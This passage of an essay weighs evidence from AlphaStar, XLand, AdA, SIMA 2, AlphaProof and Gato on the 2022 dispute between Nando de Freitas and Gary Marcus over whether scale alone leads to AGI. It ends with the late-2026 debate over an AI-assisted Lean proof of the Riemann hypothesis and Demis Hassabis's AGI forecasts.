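The group also offered no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, which matters because Marcus's complaint was partly that these methods need so much data. In *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) argued that a single number cannot adequately represent several conflicting aims, such as getting a job done and avoiding harm, and that agents should handle these aims separately. Their objection is more about what kind of agent we would get than about whether it would be capable.

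### From StarCraft to unseen tasks

DeepMind's later game-playing agents addressed some of Marcus's doubts more directly. AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a real-time war game in which players manage an economy and an army without seeing most of what their opponent is doing. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues reported in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's official server.

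AlphaStar shows that reinforcement learning can reach a very high level without full information. However, it first learned by imitating human games, did not use AlphaZero's tree search, and needed a separately trained agent for each of the game's three races. It therefore broadened the range of reinforcement learning but was not much of a multi-task agent. Its training included opponents designed to find weaknesses in the main agents, and Tseng and colleagues considered this kind of varied opposition a promising route to robustness in Go.

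*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes an attempt by DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team to train agents that could play many different games. The team built XLand, a simulated 3D world that can generate vast numbers of games with different landscapes, objects and goals. The final agents each played about 700,000 games in training, and the team then tested them on games they hadn't trained on, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. They earned at least some reward on almost every test that a person could do. This is evidence that a single agent can learn many tasks and transfer what it learned to new ones. But earning some reward is a weak standard, and the new games used the same physics and kinds of object as the old ones.

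AdA, the 2023 successor to XLand's first agents, had to work out unfamiliar tasks by trying them several times. Its network stayed fixed during the test, but it could remember earlier attempts and adjust its behaviour. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the Adaptive Agent Team reported that AdA adapted to new tasks about as quickly as people did. This is better evidence of transfer than the first agents gave, because AdA had learned how to explore and learn, much as Botvinick and colleagues had proposed. It also counts against the idea that deep reinforcement learning can only memorise. However, the test tasks all came from one simulator, and AdA had already practised on an enormous number of other tasks there.

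SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, moved from that simulator to commercial 3D games, which it plays by looking at the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. It can follow instructions in games it did not train on, so it is a multi-task agent with some transfer between games from different companies. But SIMA 2 is built on Gemini, Google's large language model, which learned from a huge amount of human text and images. Much of its general knowledge therefore came from outside games, so we can learn little from its success about whether skill at games produces general intelligence.

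None of these agents was tested for weaknesses in anything like the way KataGo was. Their results weaken Marcus's argument about transfer much more than his argument about robustness.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's approach outside games, to mathematical proof. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. As in AlphaZero, a network guides a tree search, here through possible proof steps. When Lean accepts a complete proof, the network learns from it. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes how AlphaProof was trained on about 80 million formal problems, which another model had translated from ordinary mathematical language.

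At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest one. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and the two programs' combined score was one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof needed up to three days for some of them, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained on variations of the problem it was trying to solve.

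Marcus wrote in 2018 that there was "no particular reason to think" that AlphaZero's machinery would solve other hard problems. AlphaProof is good evidence that he underestimated its reach. Unlike board games, mathematics has no opponent, and the number of possible next steps in a proof is unlimited. But proving theorems in Lean shares the features that Marcus thought made board games easy: the rules are fixed, nothing is hidden, and the computer can check an attempt with little computation. AlphaProof therefore does little to weaken his argument about medicine, politics or everyday life. The method may be limited to problems whose solutions a computer can reliably check, a class much wider than board games but far from all problems.

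AlphaProof also supports Marcus's case for hybrid systems, as he pointed out in 2024. It combines a neural network with tree search and the symbolic proof checker Lean, which made the training signal trustworthy. But systems can also succeed without this design. In July 2025, an advanced version of Gemini reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by writing its proofs in ordinary language, without Lean.

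## Gato and the claim that only scale remains

Gato prompted Nando de Freitas's claim about scale. Unlike AlphaZero, which learned by playing, the network learned by imitation, much as a language model learns to continue a text.

### How Gato works

Gato treats every task as predicting the next item in a sequence. Reed and colleagues first converted all its data into tokens, the small units that a language model reads and writes:

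- **Text** becomes pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 32,000.
- **Images** become squares of 16 × 16 pixels, in reading order.
- **Button presses** become whole numbers.
- **Joint positions and movements** become whole numbers too, each standing for one of 1,024 narrow ranges of values.

A recorded Atari game is then one long sequence: the first screen, a separator, the player's button press, the next screen, and so on.

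A transformer with 24 layers processes this sequence. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token, and training determines which earlier tokens count most. After the last layer, the network outputs a probability for each possible next token. Gato has about 1.2 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The team kept it this small so that it could control a real robot arm without delays.

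Training reduces this loss:

L = −Σ mₗ · log p(sₗ | s₁, …, sₗ₋₁)

Here sₗ is the token at position l, and mₗ is 1 if that token is text or an action and 0 otherwise. Gato therefore learns to predict words and actions but not the next image. The token for a recorded button press adds 0.69 to the loss if Gato gives it a probability of 50%, and 0.11 if Gato gives it 90%.

The actions came from specialist agents trained with reinforcement learning. The team kept only the recordings that reached at least 80% of the specialist's best sustained score. Gato imitated these recordings and did no trial and error of its own. About 85% of its training sequences came from these control tasks, and the rest were text and images.

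To start a task, Gato receives part of a successful demonstration, which shows it what to do. It then processes the current observation, produces an action token by token, and receives the next observation. Its context window holds only 1,024 tokens, too few for it to learn a new task from demonstrations alone, so the team had to fine-tune it for new tasks by training it further on examples of them.

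### What Gato could do

Gato scored more than half as well as the specialists on over 450 of its 604 tasks, on a scale where random play counts as zero. It reached the level of an average person on 23 Atari games. A version of the same size trained only on Atari reached that level on 44, so Gato's broader training made it worse at Atari. Gato's conversation was much weaker, and Reed and colleagues described its replies as often superficial or factually wrong.

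The team also tested whether Gato's training helped it learn new tasks. They left four tasks out of the training data, then fine-tuned a smaller, 364-million-parameter version of Gato on a limited number of demonstrations of each.

| New task | Effect of earlier training |
|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a moving cart | Training on all the data worked best. Text and images alone did not help. |
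| Assembly with a simulated robot arm | Training on all the data worked best, by a smaller margin. Text and images alone made the result worse. |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Training on other tasks in that world was enough to approach the maximum score. Text and images alone also helped. |
| Boxing, an Atari game | No benefit. A network with no earlier training seemed to do better. |

Reed and colleagues suspected that Boxing's screen looked too different from everything else in the data. This is a serious limit, since the data included dozens of other Atari games.

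Gato did better with a real robot arm. In all its training data, the arm stacked a red block on a blue one. The team recorded 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes, and fine-tuned Gato on these and some simulated demonstrations. Gato then succeeded 60% of the time, while a baseline trained from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts (0.5%). Reed and colleagues do not make clear whether the baseline was also trained on the simulated demonstrations, but those seem unlikely to explain so large a gap. Gato had transferred something useful from its earlier training, although the new task used the same arm and the same kind of blocks.

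### The exchange of May 2022

Tristan Greene, a writer at The Next Web, argued in an opinion piece that Gato was not a step towards AGI. Greene compared it to a games console that stores 600 games, because he saw it as a bundle of narrow models. The comparison is too dismissive. Having one game on a console doesn't make another easier to learn, but Gato's earlier training helped with three of the four new tasks in the table.

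De Freitas answered on 14 May with the thread in which he declared the game over. He wrote that models still had to become bigger, safer, more efficient and faster, with "smarter memory", more modalities (kinds of input and output) and "INNOVATIVE DATA". Solving these problems would deliver AGI, he claimed, and "philosophy about symbols" was unnecessary because big networks "have no issue creating them and manipulating them". He also endorsed Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the computer scientist Rich Sutton, whose essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods which exploit more computing power eventually beat handcrafted knowledge.

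Marcus read the thread that morning and replied with *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*. "Alt Intelligence" was his name for using huge amounts of data, often records of human behaviour, as a substitute for intelligence. He had three main objections:

- Neural networks still made the kinds of error that the cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Steven Pinker had pointed out in 1988.
- Success on some problems does not guarantee success on the rest.
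- Most of the world's software still depends on knowledge that people have written into it.

Marcus's main example was DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which handled the request "a red cube on top of a blue cube" badly. He thought this showed that large networks did have trouble with symbols.

Marcus also quoted Murray Shanahan, a DeepMind researcher who shared his doubts. Shanahan had seen "very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone" would lead to human-level generalisation. He had also publicly documented mistakes by Flamingo, DeepMind's model for answering questions about images.

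Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, joined the debate on 17 May. According to The Decoder's *General AI through scaling*, he considered scaling necessary but not sufficient. He thought machines would also have to learn how the world works by observing it, as babies do, and plan at several levels of detail. LeCun therefore agreed with Marcus that important ideas were missing, but wanted ideas compatible with the way neural networks learn. Scientific American later reported that LeCun considered neurosymbolic methods "incompatible" with that way of learning.

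Later in 2022 Marcus wrote that de Freitas "never replied" to his criticisms, and no public reply seems to contradict this. De Freitas has since left DeepMind, and it is unclear whether he would still defend the thread as written.

### Two meanings of "scale"

"Scale" can be read narrowly, as making the same design larger and training it on more data, or broadly, as everything on de Freitas's list, including better memory and new kinds of data.

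De Freitas clearly meant the broad one. His example of useful research on memory was S4, a non-transformer network design for long sequences. Marcus called the opposing view "Scaling-Uber-Alles" but admitted that the name was "not entirely fair", because de Freitas knew that bigger models alone would not be enough.

The narrow claim is easier to test, but de Freitas wrote something closer to the broad one. The broad claim is hard to prove wrong because almost any improvement to a neural network could count as smarter memory or more innovative data. It does rule out a need for built-in symbols, which is what he and Marcus actually disagreed about.

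### The evidence in 2022

Gato provided only modest support for either version. Reed and colleagues compared three sizes, with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. The larger networks did better at every stage of training, but this comparison covered only tasks from the training data. It also spanned only a fifteenfold increase in size, which is a small basis for a forecast about AGI.

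When the team fine-tuned all three sizes of Gato to stack blocks of unfamiliar shapes in simulation, the larger networks generally needed fewer demonstrations, although the middle one did badly with a single demonstration. So size helped Gato adapt to a new task as well as perform familiar ones, at least when the new task was close to the old ones. The team did not repeat the Boxing test with a larger network, so we don't know whether size would have helped there.

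Marcus's inference from errors was also weak. He himself noted that an earlier model handled the two cubes better than DALL-E 2. The mistake may therefore have come from DALL-E 2's design rather than from a defect that all neural networks share. DALL-E 2 is also an image generator, so its mistake is weak evidence about Gato.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes about AI, made a more general objection in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*. He compared the language models of the time to brains thousands of times smaller than a human one. If a small network reasons badly and a larger one reasons better, the remaining mistakes are not strong evidence that a still larger one will fail. Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, accepted that models kept improving but denied that this settled the matter. Improvement doesn't guarantee that a problem will disappear,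 but to show that one would last, Marcus needed to find a kind of mistake that stayed about as common as models grew, not just list current mistakes.

### Marcus's predictions

In late 2022 Marcus suggested three ways in which scaling might stop short of AGI.

The first was a shortage of data. He cited a proof by William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen that language models like those of the time might need an infeasible amount of text to learn what sentences mean, though he warned that the proof made too many assumptions "to be taken as gospel". The second was a shortage of computing power. A manuscript he was contributing to estimated that scaling up to master BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, would take more than a quarter of US electricity consumption.

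Neither shortage had stopped progress by December 2026, but there are signs that adding data and computing power began to bring smaller gains. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, quoted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that scaling laws were observations and not laws of physics. Marcus also pointed to Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which still made basic mistakes although it had used 15 times as much computing power as Grok 2. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, whom de Freitas's thread had called right, came to see 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected another age of research to follow. This evidence supports Marcus against the narrow reading of scale, but it doesn't show that a shortage of data or electricity caused the smaller gains.

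Third, Marcus suggested that some important tasks might not improve with scale. His example was a test by Laura Ruis and colleagues of implicature, which is what a speaker implies without saying it. If someone asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and the answer is "I wore gloves", people understand it as a no. The best model scored 80.6%, and size made almost no difference for most models. Marcus wrote that a permanent limit of about 80% on even one such task might end the case for scaling.

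One round of tests could not justify the word "permanent", but the results are evidence against relying on size alone. If most models barely improved as they grew, the best one may have done better because of how its developers trained it. That would fit the broad reading of scale, since a better training method does not require built-in symbols.

### What developers added after Gato

AI has come a long way since Gato. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *No. 035* (Torres, 2026) describes the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, the proof-checking language that AlphaProof also used. The Lean community confirmed the proof the next day. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had used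 Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines within a week.

Size accounts for only part of language models' progress. Developers also added reinforcement learning, often on problems whose answers a computer can check. They let models reason for longer before answering and gave them tools to search the web, run programs or submit proofs to Lean.

Longer reasoning is the hardest of these to classify. Marcus called it "a new thing to try to scale", because a model can use more or less computing power on each answer. He expected it to help mainly with mathematics and programming, where developers can produce large amounts of verified data. Someone who reads "scale" narrowly would call it a new method, but it easily fits the spirit of de Freitas's list.

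When an AI system uses tools, advocates of scaling and advocates of hybrid systems can both claim its success. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, written after the source code of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code leaked, Marcus pointed to a 3,167-line component of ordinary software full of handwritten if-then rules. He concluded that the agent was better "because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling. He likewise counts any system that runs code as a hybrid, because symbolic software does an important part of the work.

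The leaked code shows that Claude Code is a hybrid in this sense, but not how much of the agent's ability comes from the handwritten part. To find out, someone would have to run the same model with and without that part, as DeepMind did when it tested AlphaGo Zero without search. Marcus offered no such comparison. His definition is also very broad, because nearly every useful AI product surrounds its network with ordinary software.

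De Freitas's thread suggests a different interpretation. "Symbols are tools in the world", he wrote, and a network that writes a program and decides when to run it is using symbols as tools, much as a person can use a calculator without having one in their head. In *The algebraic mind*, Marcus had argued that the mind itself manipulates symbols, which is a stronger claim than that symbolic tools are useful. The success of tools clearly supports the weaker claim but not necessarily the stronger one, since a network could use them well even if no one had built symbols into it.

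Sutton still rejects Marcus's approach. He told *Nature* that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". This objection to designing a system's reasoning by hand applies less to Lean, which only checks a model's proof and does not specify how to find it.

### Marcus and Hassabis in late 2026

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that AGI had arrived. If it had, he argued, Claude would not have needed months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. He also stressed how much the work depended on Lean and on mathlib, Lean's library of more than two million lines of human-written mathematics. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. He compared the result to the 1997 victory of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov, which led to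 little outside chess.

Needing guidance doesn't show that a system falls short of human ability, because human mathematicians also need help with the hardest problems. Some AI mathematics also needs less guidance. Torres cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt.

The comparison with Deep Blue doesn't fit well either. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude also writes software and answers questions on almost any subject. Marcus's point about checking is stronger, because the limit that applied to AlphaProof also applies to Claude's proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, accepts a similar limit but finds it much less reassuring. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment in which Yudkowsky expected the methods to work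 for "anything you can definitely test" and noted that this includes improving AI itself.

In October 2026, Demis Hassabis told the *Wall Street Journal* that AGI was two to three years away, Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Earlier that year, he had estimated three to five years.

Hassabis's short forecast does not commit him to the narrow reading of scale. In January he had told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends, "has not been cracked yet". He also wanted AI systems to have better memory, which de Freitas had listed in 2022.

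Hassabis has also proposed a demanding standard for AGI, which he calls the Einstein test. As 程 (2026) describes it in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, developers would give an AI only the scientific knowledge from before 1901 and see whether it could work out, without hints, what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. The Riemann proof doesn't meet that standard, because mathematicians had posed the question long before and Alpöge guided the search for an answer.
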